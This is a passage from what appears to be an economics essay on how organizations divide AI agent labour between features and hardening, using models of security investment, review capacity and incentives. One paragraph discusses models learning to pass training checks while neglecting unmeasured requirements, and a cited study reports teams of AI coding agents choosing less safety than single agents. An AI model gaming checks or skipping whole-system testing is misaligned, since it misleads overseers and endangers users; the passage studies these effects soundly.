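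Reversals are closer to actual failure, but they count only faults that somebody notices quickly and chooses to fix by undoing the change. A security flaw can go unnoticed in a product for years. If fewer people read the code, the number of reversals could even fall, because fewer faults would be found. Developers can also repair a fault with a new change, and bug-fix pull requests per developer at the company grew 2.6 times, faster than those for features. The researchers couldn't tell whether these fixed old defects or new ones.

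The number of failures can also grow while the failure rate stays steady. At the company, reversals per developer rose 1.4 times even as their share of all changes fell. Customers are affected by how many faults reach them, so a firm that triples its changes needs a much lower failure rate to keep its service as reliable.

Outages would be a better measure, and the main source on them is DORA, Google's research programme on how teams deliver software. *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer and colleagues, 2025) draws on a survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals. Summarizing the findings in *DORA 2025*, Harvey (2025) writes that AI use was associated with higher throughput but often with lower stability. Google Cloud (2025) attributes the instability to more changes passing through weak testing and slow feedback. Harvey told TechTarget it was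 no surprise that throughput improved first, since teams always face pressure to move faster.

This is a correlation in survey answers. Teams that adopt AI eagerly may also take more risks. Google sells AI coding tools, which gives it little reason to exaggerate a finding that reflects badly on them.

In 2026, DORA published a newer report, on the return on investment from AI. According to the blog post *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026), the report found that incidents per pull request rose 242% and monthly incidents rose nearly 60%. Both figures can be true of the same teams over the same period only if their pull requests fell by about half, but the post also describes teams completing more work. The figures may come from different samples, so they are weak evidence of how much outages have increased.

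The post also cites the report's model, in which the share of changes that fail rises from 5% to 6% after a team adopts AI. A team that also doubles its output would go from 5 failures per 100 changes to 12 per 200, or 2.4 times as many failures in the same period. If each failure takes as long to repair as before, repairs would take 2.4 times as long in total.

Evidence on security is thinner. He, Miller and colleagues note that controlled experiments have given mixed results on whether developers write more or less secure code with AI help, and those experiments mostly tested older tools. None of the field studies above counts breaches or exploited flaws. Counting reported vulnerabilities wouldn't be enough to tell whether code has become less secure, because agents now search for flaws as well as write code, so a rise in reports could mean worse code or better searching.

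## What share of the work should go to hardening?

In the simplest economic model, the best share of work to devote to hardening depends on whether AI speeds up one kind of work more than the other, and on how well extra features can make up for weak reliability. Cheaper AI labour does not by itself change that share. The cost of a security breach and the amount of agent output that people can check also matter.

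### Dividing a fixed amount of labour

Suppose a firm has a fixed amount of agent labour, counted in tokens, and splits it into *L_f* for features and *L_h* for hardening. One unit of labour yields *A_f* of new function or *A_h* of reliability, so the firm ends up with *F* = *A_f* × *L_f* and *H* = *A_h* × *L_h*. The value of the product combines the two:

*V* = (*a* × *F*^*r* + (1 − *a*) × *H*^*r*)^(1/*r*), where *r* = (*s* − 1)/*s*.

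This is the same type of function that Demirer and colleagues use to combine code with human effort. The parameter *a* is the weight on features, and *s* is the elasticity of substitution between features and hardening. If *s* is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of either one limits the value of the whole product. If *s* is above 1, they are substitutes, and more of one can make up for a lack of the other.

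At the best split, the last unit of labour adds the same value in either use. Otherwise the firm could gain by moving some labour across. After cancelling a common factor, that condition is

*a* × *A_f* × *F*^(*r* − 1) = (1 − *a*) × *A_h* × *H*^(*r* − 1).

Replacing *F* and *H* with labour times productivity and rearranging gives

(*L_h*/*L_f*)^(1 − *r*) = ((1 − *a*)/*a*) × (*A_h*/*A_f*)^*r*.

Since 1 − *r* equals 1/*s*, raising both sides to the power *s* gives the best ratio of hardening labour to feature labour:

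*L_h*/*L_f* = ((1 − *a*)/*a*)^*s* × (*A_h*/*A_f*)^(*s* − 1).

The total amount of labour does not appear in this formula, so a firm that can afford ten times as many tokens should do ten times as much of both hardening and feature work. Only the ratio of productivity in hardening to productivity in features matters, so if AI speeds up both equally, the best split stays the same.

If AI speeds up feature work more than hardening, the best hardening share depends on *s*. If the two are complements, the share should rise, because features are now plentiful and reliability limits the product. If they are substitutes, it should fall, because the firm gains most by doing more feature work.

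The table shows the size of the effect when feature productivity quadruples at a firm that gives features a weight of 0.8 and starts out equally productive at both kinds of work.

| Elasticity *s* | Best hardening share at first | Best share after feature productivity quadruples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (complements) | 33% | 50% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 (substitutes) | 6% | 1.5% |

These numbers are illustrative, chosen to make the arithmetic easy, but they show that the weight on hardening is a poor guide to its share of the labour. A weight of 0.2 can justify a share of either a third or a seventeenth.

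A firm can increase its hardening share and still produce more features. At *s* = 0.5, the firm triples its feature output and does 50% more hardening. At *s* = 2, feature output roughly quadruples and the amount of hardening falls by about three-quarters.

A falling share doesn't prove that a firm is neglecting hardening. Suppose agents become four times as good at hardening, perhaps because they learn to find and patch security flaws, but no better at building features. At *s* = 0.5, the formula's best hardening share then falls from 33% to 20%, yet the firm gets 2.4 times as much hardening done.

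*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) proves a similar rule for a two-sector economy in which wages and prices adjust. When AI capacity grows in one sector, employment in the other rises if the elasticity is below 1, stays the same if it is exactly 1, and falls if it is above 1.

For most established products, it seems better to treat hardening and features as complements. A bank's customers would get little from new payment features if transfers kept going missing. But ten colleagues who will use a prototype for a month may happily put up with crashes in return for more features. One company can easily own both kinds of software, so a single company-wide share for hardening is probably wrong for most of its products.

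The elasticity of 0.25 that Demirer and colleagues estimated is for code and human effort, so it can't be used for how customers trade features against reliability. It's also unclear which way AI has moved the productivity ratio in ordinary software, since a rise in bug fixes could come from better fixing or more bugs. For AI companies the direction is somewhat clearer, if Chan and colleagues are right that safety research is harder to speed up than capability research. The safety share should then rise as AI takes over more research, provided that safety and capability are complements.

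### How much protection is worth buying

Economists have studied security more than any other part of hardening, because part of its value is easy to express in money as losses avoided. The standard model comes from *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002). A firm wants to protect one set of information, such as a customer list. Without further protection, an attack would succeed with probability *v*. *L* is the loss from a successful attack multiplied by the chance that anyone attacks, so the expected loss is *vL*. Spending *z* lowers the probability of success, and each additional dollar lowers it by less. The firm should keep spending until the last dollar reduces the expected loss by one dollar.

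In one of the cases that Gordon and Loeb work through, spending lowers the probability to *v*/(*kz* + 1), where *k* measures how productive the spending is. The net benefit is *vL* − *vL*/(*kz* + 1) − *z*. It reaches its maximum where *kvL*/(*kz* + 1)² = 1, so the best spending is

*z* = (√(*kvL*) − 1)/*k*,

or nothing if *kvL* is 1 or less.

In this example, *L* = $10 million and *z* is measured in millions. The first row below is the starting point. In the second, AI makes protection four times as productive, and in the third, AI also makes attacks cheaper, so more of them would succeed.

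| Situation | *v* | *k* | Best spending | Chance that an attack succeeds | Spending as a share of expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 1 | $1.24 million | 22% | 25% |
| Better protection | 0.5 | 4 | $0.87 million | 11% | 17% |
| Better protection, cheaper attacks | 0.9 | 4 | $1.25 million | 15% | 14% |

Better tools let the firm spend 30% less and still halve the chance of a breach. In the last row, cheaper attacks push spending back to about its level in the first. A manager who looked only at the budget would therefore miss large changes in both the threat and the defence.

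Better tools can also raise spending. A smaller firm with *L* = $1 million and the same starting values should spend nothing, because the first dollar would save only 50 cents. If *k* rises to 4, the firm should spend about $104,000. Under this formula, spending rises as tools improve until *kvL* reaches 4, then falls. Cheap security agents could therefore lead small firms to start paying for protection just as large firms cut back.

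Gordon and Loeb's best-known result is that, for the two families of formulas they studied, the best amount to spend on security never exceeds 1/*e*, or about 37%, of the expected loss. For the formula used here, the limit is 25%. Both limits are percentages of the expected loss, not of a firm's budget or its agents' time.

*Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) turns the model into a procedure. The firm lists its sets of information, estimates a loss and a breach probability for each, and adds protection a million dollars at a time as long as each additional million reduces the expected loss by at least a million. In the paper's example, the firm should spend $4 million protecting a $100 million database with a 60% chance of a breach, but only $3 million on one of the same value with an 80% chance, because the first three million already remove nearly all of its risk. Allocating money by vulnerability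 alone would therefore be a mistake, since the return depends on how much risk the next dollar removes.

The 37% ceiling depends on the shape of the formula. Gordon and Loeb left open whether it holds for every formula that meets their general conditions. Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* shows that it does not. In one case where a firm can remove a threat completely by spending enough, the best level of spending approaches 50% of the expected loss. With one technical condition relaxed, it can approach 100%.

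If every dollar saves slightly more than a dollar until the last hole is closed, the firm should keep spending until then, and it will have spent nearly the whole expected loss. Work on a finite list of known bugs may be closer to this case than to Gordon and Loeb's smooth curves. Set-up costs can also push the best level of spending above the 37% ceiling. Gordon and Loeb assume there are none, and note that a fixed cost would come on top of the 37%. An organization faces such a cost if it has to build a test environment before its agents can do useful security work.

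This makes some current advice look too confident. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the ceiling to the cost of reviewing and restricting AI agents, and concludes that a programme spending more than about a third of the expected harm is over-insuring. A firm can't know that without evidence about how quickly the returns to review diminish. More usefully, the same work points out that an organization can't estimate the expected harm until it can reconstruct what its agents did.

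Gordon and Loeb also hold the threat fixed, while real attackers respond to defences. *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) models AI as helping an attacker in two ways, by making attacks stronger and by making existing defences less effective. The second effect grows with the amount of defence, since there is more to get around. The optimal spending on defence is higher than in Gordon and Loeb's result, but breaches still become more likely. Under Bono's formula, if AI makes attacks twice as strong and defences half as effective, the chance of a breach doubles even when the defender adjusts its spending to the new optimum.

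Bono thinks defenders can narrow the gap, but not close it, by having agents attack their own systems first, because a defender has to turn each discovered flaw into a change that doesn't break anything, while an attacker needs only one way in. In a separate model with a rational attacker, *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) finds that a defender may do best to spend up to the entire potential loss. The best spending can also jump from everything to nothing when the system's initial vulnerability changes slightly, so a fixed security percentage would be a bad rule in that setting.

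Agents can also add to the risk. In *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, Choi (2026) models a firm that chooses its AI deployment and security spending together. Choi assumes that firms give more capable systems wider data access and more authority before access controls have caught up, so a breach does more damage. In the model, the firm spends √(*λθ*) − 1 on security per unit of AI deployed, where *θ* is the AI's capability and *λ* is the severity of a breach. With *λ* = 4, raising capability from 1 to 4 triples security spending per unit and leads the firm to deploy less AI.

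The effect disappears if each agent gets only the access its task requires. Choi doesn't claim that capability and access always rise together, and the surveys cited to support the assumption don't test it directly. Still, the model is a reason to do some hardening early, because a firm that sorts out its access controls before upgrading its agents may need to devote a smaller share of the work to hardening afterwards.

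### When people cannot check any more

Agent labour often becomes useful only after a person has checked it, but the calculations so far treat all of it as useful. Demirer and colleagues model this limit by setting an agent's usable output to the smaller of the amount it produces and the amount people have time to review.

Suppose a firm's reviewers can check 300 changes a month and each unit of agent labour writes one change. The first 300 units each add a usable change, and the 301st adds nothing. Fixes and tests need review too, so moving agents from features to hardening doesn't avoid the limit. The firm should rank work by its value per hour of review. A fix worth $400 that takes half an hour to check should go ahead of a feature worth $900 that takes an hour and a half.

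The firm can also assign some agents to speed up checks, for example by writing tests, tracing what a change affects or filtering out bad submissions. In the table, each unit of this work is assumed to let reviewers handle either two more changes or half a change more. The split is best when agents write exactly as many changes as people can check.

| Agent labour (units a month) | Share for checking, if each unit adds 2 checks | Usable changes | Share for checking, if each unit adds 0.5 | Usable changes |
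|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0% | 300 | 0% | 300 |
| 1,000 | 23% | 767 | 47% | 533 |
| 2,000 | 28% | 1,433 | 57% | 867 |
| 10,000 | 32% | 6,767 | 65% | 3,533 |

In this example, unlike in the first formula, more agent labour raises the hardening share, because human time is fixed and becomes relatively scarcer. The share is also larger when agents are worse at helping reviewers. But if agents cannot help reviewers at all, every unit of agent labour beyond the first 300 is wasted until the firm hires more people or finds a way to check work that takes less human time.

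Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, develop this idea for the whole economy. They compare the cost of having AI do a task with the cost of having a person verify the result. More computing power lowers the first cost. The second is

cost to verify = *w* × *t*/*S*,

where *w* is the expert's wage, *t* is how long a mistake takes to show itself and *S* is the expert's experience. A compiler error appears in milliseconds, while a bad design decision may take years to cause trouble. People can afford to verify a task only if this cost is below the budget for checking it. Halving the delay before mistakes appear therefore does as much good as doubling the budget, which is a strong argument for spending agent labour on monitoring and tests.

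The difficult cases are tasks that are cheap to automate and too expensive to verify. Demirer and colleagues give unreviewed output no value, but Catalini and colleagues expect firms to use it anyway and to pass some of the risk on to others. They measure the resulting harm as

(1 − *τ*) × (1 − verified share) × agent labour,

where *τ* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the agents' work matches what people intended. If *τ* is 0.9 and people verify 30% of 1,000 units of work, the harm is 70 units. If the firm expands to 10,000 units and wants no more harm than before, it has to verify 93% of them. At the company that He, Agarwal and colleagues studied, the share that people reviewed fell instead.

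Catalini and colleagues warn that having AI verify AI creates false confidence, because models with similar weaknesses will miss the same mistakes. The warning is plausible, but their equations represent the problem with a large penalty whose size they assume rather than estimate. A firm can reduce the problem by using checks that don't depend on the model's judgement, such as tests with a known right answer.

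Survey evidence suggests that automated review alone does not relieve reviewers. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports on 2,590 survey responses from a large multinational software company. People who used AI for review had no less difficulty keeping up with the volume of pull requests. Overloaded reviewers may be more likely to use AI, which would hide some of its benefit. Developers found it most useful when the organization set aside resources for review, authors did more of the checking before submitting, and reviewers concentrated on what mattered most.

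Firms often notice late that their capacity to review code is limited. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) observes that companies tend to budget for AI licences before they budget for verifying what the AI produces. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites data from Faros AI in which teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, while review time rose by 91%. These figures come from a software vendor and don't isolate the effect of AI, but they are what we would expect if code arrives faster than people can read it.

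Giving reviewers more time also does little if they approve changes without reading them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that verifying a change should take less effort than accepting it uncritically, and cites experiments in which people checked AI output more carefully when checking was easier. Using agents to write short, testable accounts of changes could therefore make review better as well as faster.

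### What the models leave out

The biggest gap is that a firm can count its tokens but has no established way to measure its own *a* or *s*, or the productivity *k* of its security spending. It can still learn something from small experiments. If a team moves a tenth of its agents from features to hardening for three months, and customers don't react and incident rates don't change, the old share probably wasn't much too low. Rare breaches wouldn't show up in such a short trial, though.

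Most of these calculations also cover a single period. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) adds attacks that arrive in bursts, but for software a bigger omission is the way neglect builds up. The Cursor study linked complexity in one month to slower work in the next, so clean-up today also speeds up later feature work. A model that counts only this month's benefits will underestimate how much clean-up is worth doing.

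Human skill also builds up over time, and Catalini and colleagues point out that people learn to verify work partly by doing it themselves. In their model, if automation halves people's hands-on work and no deliberate practice replaces it, their experience eventually halves and, at unchanged wages, each check costs twice as much. Training junior engineers might therefore belong in the hardening budget, even though no measure of agent labour would include it.

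Gordon and Loeb exclude catastrophic losses. They assume a firm that cares only about average outcomes, and they note that a risk-averse firm should spend more on security. Excluding catastrophes matters little for a leaked price list but a great deal for a company whose models could cause a disaster. Apart from the calculation of harm from unverified work, the worked examples above count only the firm's own gains and losses, not harm to outsiders, and assume that everyone in the firm has good reason to choose the best split.

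## Why might organizations underinvest in hardening?

An organization underinvests in hardening when it does less than would be best, either for itself or for everyone its software affects. A firm can choose the level of hardening that maximizes its own profit and still do too little for outsiders. Most explanations for underinvestment come from economics and management research that long predates AI agents, so applying them to automated labour takes some guesswork.

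### Rewards for work that is easy to count

Managers can count the features a team merges, but not the breaches that hardening prevents. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) analyze how this difference in measurability affects incentive pay. They start from a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect curiosity and creative thinking and teach only the basic skills tested.

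In the model, a worker divides limited attention between tasks, and the employer can measure only some of them. The worker will put in a certain amount of effort for a fixed salary and needs a reward to do more. With one measured and one unmeasured task, and ignoring errors in measurement, the best reward for an extra hour on the measured task is

reward = *B*₁ − *d* × *B*₂.

*B*₁ is the value to the employer of another hour on the measured task, and *B*₂ is the value of another hour on the unmeasured one. The last term, *d*, is how much unmeasured work the worker drops for each extra hour of measured work.

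Suppose an hour of a developer's time is worth $100 on features and $150 on hardening. If each extra hour on features displaces half an hour of hardening, the best bonus for feature work is $100 minus $75, or $25 an hour, a quarter of what the work is worth. If it displaces 0.8 hours, the same calculation gives −$20, so the firm does better with no feature bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a similar result for a builder whose client can measure whether the work is on time but not how carefully it is done. If the job is worthless without some care, the best contract pays a fixed fee with no bonus for finishing on time.

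But this theory describes what a well-informed employer would do, and such an employer would avoid the problem. Holmstrom and Milgrom use it to explain why so many people earn fixed salaries. The employer can also monitor quality, or give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, so that strong rewards for the first don't draw effort away from the second's tasks. We should therefore expect underinvestment only where firms reward countable output too strongly. The company that told its engineers to double their merged pull requests might be an example, although its basic quality measures held up.

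When agents do the work, people's incentives probably still matter most. A manager whose promotion depends on launches decides how many tokens go to features, and a developer with an output target decides how carefully to check what the agents wrote. The agents don't need a bonus, and an operator can tell them to use a third of their tokens for hardening. In this they are rather like the salaried worker in the model, who is happy to divide the time however the employer prefers.

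If a developer trains a model by rewarding it for passing automated checks, the reward works like a very strong piece rate, and the model may learn to pass the checks at the expense of whatever they don't measure. Separating hardening from feature work won't help much here, because speed and care are often two aspects of the same piece of code. Holmstrom and Milgrom wrote about people, so this is an analogy, but it requires only that the checks measure part of what matters and that the model can pass them without doing the rest.

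Cheaper labour could either reduce underinvestment in hardening or make it worse. Agents can run many more tests and scans, which makes more of the hardening work measurable, and a separate group of hardening agents costs little to set up. But a developer with agents can also produce more countable output in an hour, so each hour of careful review means giving up more of that output. The second effect seems likely to dominate wherever old output targets stay in place, though this is a guess and would be wrong for many firms.

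Researchers could compare similar teams with and without output targets as they adopt agents, looking at work that nobody counts, such as written review comments. They could also compare a model's success on the checks used in training with its success on hidden checks of the same requirements. A growing gap would suggest that training had rewarded passing the checks more than doing the job.

### The capability trap

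A firm that pays no bonuses can still drift into neglecting hardening, because neglect raises output quickly, while the resulting loss of capability takes longer to appear. Repenning and Sterman (2001) call this the capability trap in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*. They draw on more than a dozen case studies in industries from telecommunications to oil.

In one model, output equals the time people spend working multiplied by the capability of the process, or how much it yields per hour. Improvement work raises capability after a delay, while wear and outdated procedures reduce it. When output falls short of its target, managers press for more. People first skip breaks and work longer, and once they have no time left, they cut maintenance, training and documentation. Output rises immediately because capability has not yet declined. When capability later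 declines, output falls short again, and the next round of pressure leaves even less time for improvement.

The table shows a simple version with invented numbers. Each person works 40 hours a week and at first spends 8 of them on improvement, just enough to keep capability at one unit of output per hour. Every month, capability loses a tenth of its level and gains 0.0125 for each weekly hour spent on improvement.

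| Months after the change | Weekly output with 4 hours of improvement | With 8 hours | With 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.0 | 32.0 | 28.0 |
| 3 | 31.1 | 32.0 | 31.8 |
| 6 | 27.6 | 32.0 | 34.6 |
| 12 | 23.1 | 32.0 | 38.0 |

The team that cut its improvement time gets more done for about three months and then falls behind. If its manager demands 36 units again in month three, the team will need almost 42 hours of production a week, so even abandoning improvement would not be enough.

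Managers may not recognize the trap, because the early results seem to prove them right. Repenning and Sterman give the example of a manager who pressures staff and gets six more productive hours per person each week. Two of those hours come from less wasted time and four from skipped improvement work. The manager sees only the total, and so overestimates the benefit by a factor of three. When output later falls, it looks to the manager as though people have slacked off. Firms also tend to promote people who rescue troubled projects, and those people then favour others like themselves.

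Some organizations do get out of the trap, though. The chemicals company Du Pont was spending 10–30% more on maintenance than the industry's leaders, relative to the value of its plants, yet its plants ran less of the time. Staff then played a simulation game that let them experience the delayed effects of planned maintenance. Direct maintenance costs fell by an average of 20% at plants that adopted the programme and rose by 7% at 23 comparable plants that did not. The adopters may have been better managed to begin with, so the programme may not explain the whole difference.

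Neglecting hardening can also be sensible. In the table, a team whose product will be thrown away within three months gains by cutting improvement work. The trap is a problem for software that people will depend on for years.

Agents could weaken the trap by cleaning up code overnight without taking anyone away from production. But improvements can go undone for reasons other than labour costs. At BP's refinery in Lima, Ohio, workers had known for eight years how to stop butane from being burned wastefully. The repair took two weeks, cost $5,000 and saved $1.5 million a year. Repenning and Sterman attribute the delay to the belief that there was no time for improvement and that the problem was outside the workers' control. Agents would not overcome such beliefs unless someone assigned them the work.

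Agents can also make capability decline faster. Code became much more complex in the open-source projects that adopted Cursor, and people still need time to understand what agents write. Cheap labour probably weakens the trap in firms that reserve agent time for clean-up before a deadline approaches, and strengthens it in firms that put every spare agent on features.

A firm could check this in its records by tracking how many tokens it uses each month to repair older code. If the firm is caught in the trap, we would expect that number to fall before deadlines and not recover, and work to slow several months later. If the number recovers after each deadline, the firm is managing a busy period.

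### Harm to others and quality that buyers cannot see

Bad incentives and the capability trap hurt the firm, but underinvesting in hardening can also be the right choice for a firm's shareholders when other people bear the damage. *Why Information Security is Hard* (Anderson, 2001) gives the example of disputed cash-machine withdrawals. In the United States the bank had to prove that the customer was wrong, while in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove that the bank was wrong. That was almost impossible, and banks in those three countries became careless.

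American banks suffered much less fraud than banks in the other countries compared, even though they spent less on security. They apparently spent the money better because they bore the losses, so a low security budget is not by itself evidence of neglect. The comparison covers a few countries whose banks also differed in other ways, but it fits Anderson's general point that problems arise when the party able to protect a system is not the one who suffers if it fails.

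Computer users also have little incentive to pay for security that protects others. According to Anderson, the economist Hal Varian observed that people might happily pay $100 to protect their own machines but were unlikely to pay even $1 to stop attackers from using those machines against Amazon or Microsoft. *Information Security Economics* compares an insecure computer to air pollution because the owner does not bear the full cost.

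In Gordon and Loeb's security model, if the firm in the earlier example bears only a quarter of the possible $10 million loss and outsiders bear the rest, the amount it is best off spending on security falls from $1.24 million to about $118,000. An attack's chance of success then rises from 22% to 45%.

Now suppose that AI makes protection four times as productive. The firm that bears a quarter of the loss raises its spending to about $309,000, and its chance of a breach falls to 22%. A firm that bore the whole loss would reduce it to 11%. Under this formula, the productivity gain lowers the risk for both firms, but the first firm's risk is still twice as high as it should be.

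Firms also have little reason to pay for quality that their customers can't see. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) developed this idea, and Anderson illustrates it with a market of 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each. Buyers can't tell them apart, so at first they offer the average, $2,000. Nobody sells a good car at that price, and once buyers notice that only bad cars are for sale, the price falls to $1,000. A software company that spends heavily on hardening may be in the same position as the owner of a good car if its customers can't tell its product from a competitor's cheaper one.

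Akerlof's paper includes a section on institutions that counteract this problem. A vendor can offer a warranty or build a reputation, and a large customer can insist on inspecting the product. Anderson is sceptical of one common remedy, independent certification, at least when the vendor pays for it, because vendors then look for the most lenient evaluator. In about half a dozen disputed cases that Anderson worked on, the main international certification scheme never proved satisfactory.

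I expect cheap AI labour to weaken the lemons problem, in which buyers can't judge a product's quality, more than the problem of harm to others. Agents should make quality easier to judge because a buyer can have them attack a product before paying for it, especially if the seller provides the source code. They won't do much for people harmed by a product they didn't buy, who can't pressure the seller by withholding a purchase.

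A researcher could test this by comparing two lists of known faults within the same firm. The first would contain faults that cost the firm money, such as billing errors and outages, and the second would contain those that mainly put outsiders at risk. If agents shortened the first list much more than the second, and the repairs were about equally difficult, the firm's incentives would be the likely reason.

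### The case for shipping early

Much of what looks like underinvestment in hardening may be a sensible decision to delay it. Anderson describes shipping on Tuesday and getting the product right by version 3 as perfectly rational in many software markets. A product that attracts users early becomes more useful to later users and attracts developers who write programs for it, so a more secure product that arrives late can lose the market.

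Customers can benefit from early release too. Suppose a product has 100 bugs that its team can fix in three months, either before or after release. The product is worth $20 a month to each of 10,000 customers, and each bug costs each customer 10 cents a month. Even with all 100 bugs, the product is worth a net $10 a month to each customer, or $300,000 in total over the three months. Customers would lose that value if the team fixed the bugs before release. If each bug cost each customer 30 cents a month instead, the product would at first do more harm than good, and the team should wait at least until it had fixed enough bugs to change that.

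Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2006) model this choice in *Sell First, Fix Later*. A manufacturer that finds a fault in a physical product has to repair every copy, but a software company can write one patch and distribute it at almost no extra cost. The company therefore has a reason to release early with more bugs and fix them once it has more customers. But in the model, a software monopolist still releases later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. In the 2003 version of the paper, under competition, the firm with the more valuable product enters earlier than a monopolist would, with more bugs at first, but also invests more in patching.

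Making a vendor bear more of the cost of defects doesn't necessarily delay release. *Patching the Cloud* compares software that customers run themselves with software that the vendor runs for them. The vendor bears more of the cost when it runs the software, yet its best strategy in the model is to release earlier, with more defects, and to patch a smaller proportion of them. The number of defects left after patching can even be lower than would be efficient for society.

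These are theoretical results, and they depend on what a bug does before someone fixes it. A patch can repair a broken menu, but it can't recover stolen medical records. Anderson's arithmetic suggests that vendors can't count on finding the dangerous flaws first. Imagine a product with a million bugs, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. An attacker with 1,000 hours a year finds about one. A defender with 10 million hours finds about 10,000, which leaves a 99% chance of having missed the attacker's bug. (Anderson gives the defender 100,000 bugs, but that would take 100 million hours.)

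Agents would let both attackers and defenders do much more testing. If both do 100 times as much and the defender fixes every bug it finds, the attacker ends the year with about 37 bugs that the defender missed. If both do 1,000 times as much, the attacker probably has none, because the defender has found almost all of them. This estimate leaves out new bugs and customers who are slow to install patches, but it suggests that more testing could make early release more dangerous before making it safer.

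Cheaper patching generally strengthens the case for shipping early, as Arora and colleagues also found in the 2003 version of their paper. The number of bugs at launch is a poor guide to whether a firm was right to ship early. We would need to know how much harm the bugs did before they were fixed, and who suffered it.

### Teams in which nobody checks the whole system

Hardening can also fail even when every agent on a project knows about the safety goal. Psychologists use the term diffusion of responsibility for the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem for someone else. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested whether something similar happens among AI agents. They gave the same software tasks to a single agent and to a team of one project manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. They did this with five Claude models, usually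 running each arrangement about 30 times per model.

In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 a patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Meeting the 95% target meant catching at least 27, which would cost at least $1,445 a patient on average, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. In the other task, they built a news recommender that was supposed to attract views while avoiding misinformation, but the popular articles were mostly misinformation.

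Teams usually chose less safety than single agents did, and the gap was not reliably smaller for more capable models. On the sepsis task, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams running Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, and about 35 points lower for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6. The two other models had gaps of 1 and 5 points. On the recommender, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, while the rest had gaps of 12 to 17.

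Srinivasan and colleagues then changed how the teams worked. In one version, the project manager made one coder responsible for the whole system's safety and authorized that coder to change anyone's code. In another, the manager wrote a document setting out the system's safety requirements. The table shows how many percentage points each arrangement added to the ordinary team's safety score, averaged across models. "n.s." means not statistically significant.

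| Arrangement | Sepsis | Recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | +24.1 | +12.4 |
| Team with a group chat | +12.5 (n.s.) | +4.3 |
| Team with a safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 (n.s.) |
| Team with a safety document | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Team with both lead and document | +31.8 | +8.5 |

A safety lead alone closed the gap on the sepsis task but hardly helped on the recommender. The most reliable combination was the lead and the document together. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when their instructions were to look for safety problems.

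To find out why, the researchers had another model read the transcripts. In the sepsis task, teams running Mythos Preview were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, less likely to notice that it missed patients, and less likely to try to fix it when they did notice. Across all five models, these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the single agent's advantage. On the recommender, they accounted for 16%, which was not significant. The 84% does not prove that the behaviours caused the gap, because the researchers observed them rather than assigning them.

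The gap may not be a failure. Srinivasan and colleagues take the single agent's choice as their target, but it isn't necessarily the right one. The safety score measures a choice between two goals, and a program that treated every patient would score perfectly at enormous cost. We also often want an agent to stay within its assigned task, since one that freely rewrites its colleagues' code can do damage too. In addition, the researchers picked tasks where earlier research had found a gap, and they tested only Claude models.

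Still, a shortage of labour doesn't easily explain the sepsis results, because the team had nine agents and the single agent worked alone. A company could have every coding agent test its own part, record a large hardening share, and still release a system that no agent had tested as a whole. Holmstrom and Milgrom also concluded that each task should have one person responsible for it, but their reason was that sharing a task exposes two people to the financial risk of its results, so the two works agree partly by coincidence.

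Cheap labour probably makes this problem more common, because companies can then replace one agent with a large team whose members each have a narrow job. It also makes the remedy cheap, since a safety lead takes up one agent. The software experiments compared only teams of one and nine, so they don't show whether the gap grows with team size. Companies could learn more by assigning safety leads at random to some real projects, recording whether any agent ran the complete system before release, and counting the failures afterwards.

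## What moves organizations to put more work into security and testing?

Breaches, executives' orders and AI tools that expose hundreds of flaws at once have led some companies to move engineers into hardening. Many organizations also have rules that halt new releases after too many failures, but there is less evidence of how much labour those rules shift to hardening. The newest European laws are too recent to have shown an effect.

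### A limit on failures

Google runs its online services with a method it calls site reliability engineering, in which a team decides in advance how often a service may fail. If a service should work 99.9% of the time, the remaining 0.1% is its error budget, which allows 43.2 minutes of complete failure every thirty days. In Datadog's *Solving Reliability Fears With Service Level Objectives*, a Google speaker explains that a target of 100% would be a mistake for almost any service, because each step towards it costs far more than the last and benefits users less.

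Under Google's *Example Error Budget Policy*, releases continue as long as the service meets its reliability target. If failures over the previous four weeks exceed the error budget, the team stops all changes except security fixes and repairs of the most urgent faults until the service meets its target again.

This rule limits total failure instead of the failure rate, so it suits a team whose agents are producing more and more code. Suppose one release in a hundred causes a 20-minute outage. Each release then uses an average of 0.2 minutes of the budget, and the team can make 216 releases in 30 days before the budget runs out. If agents enable the team to make 400, it has to cut the average downtime per release by almost half or stop releasing for part of the month.

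An error budget also sets in advance when repairs take priority over features. GitLab's *Engineering Error Budgets* describes the aim as taking the politics out of negotiations between product developers and reliability engineers. That could help a firm avoid the capability trap, since a team that has spent its budget can turn to repairs without first persuading a manager who wants more features. But that manager has to support the rule too. According to Google's *Implementing SLOs*, everyone with a stake in the service has to approve the target, and the organization has to commit to using the budget when it sets priorities.

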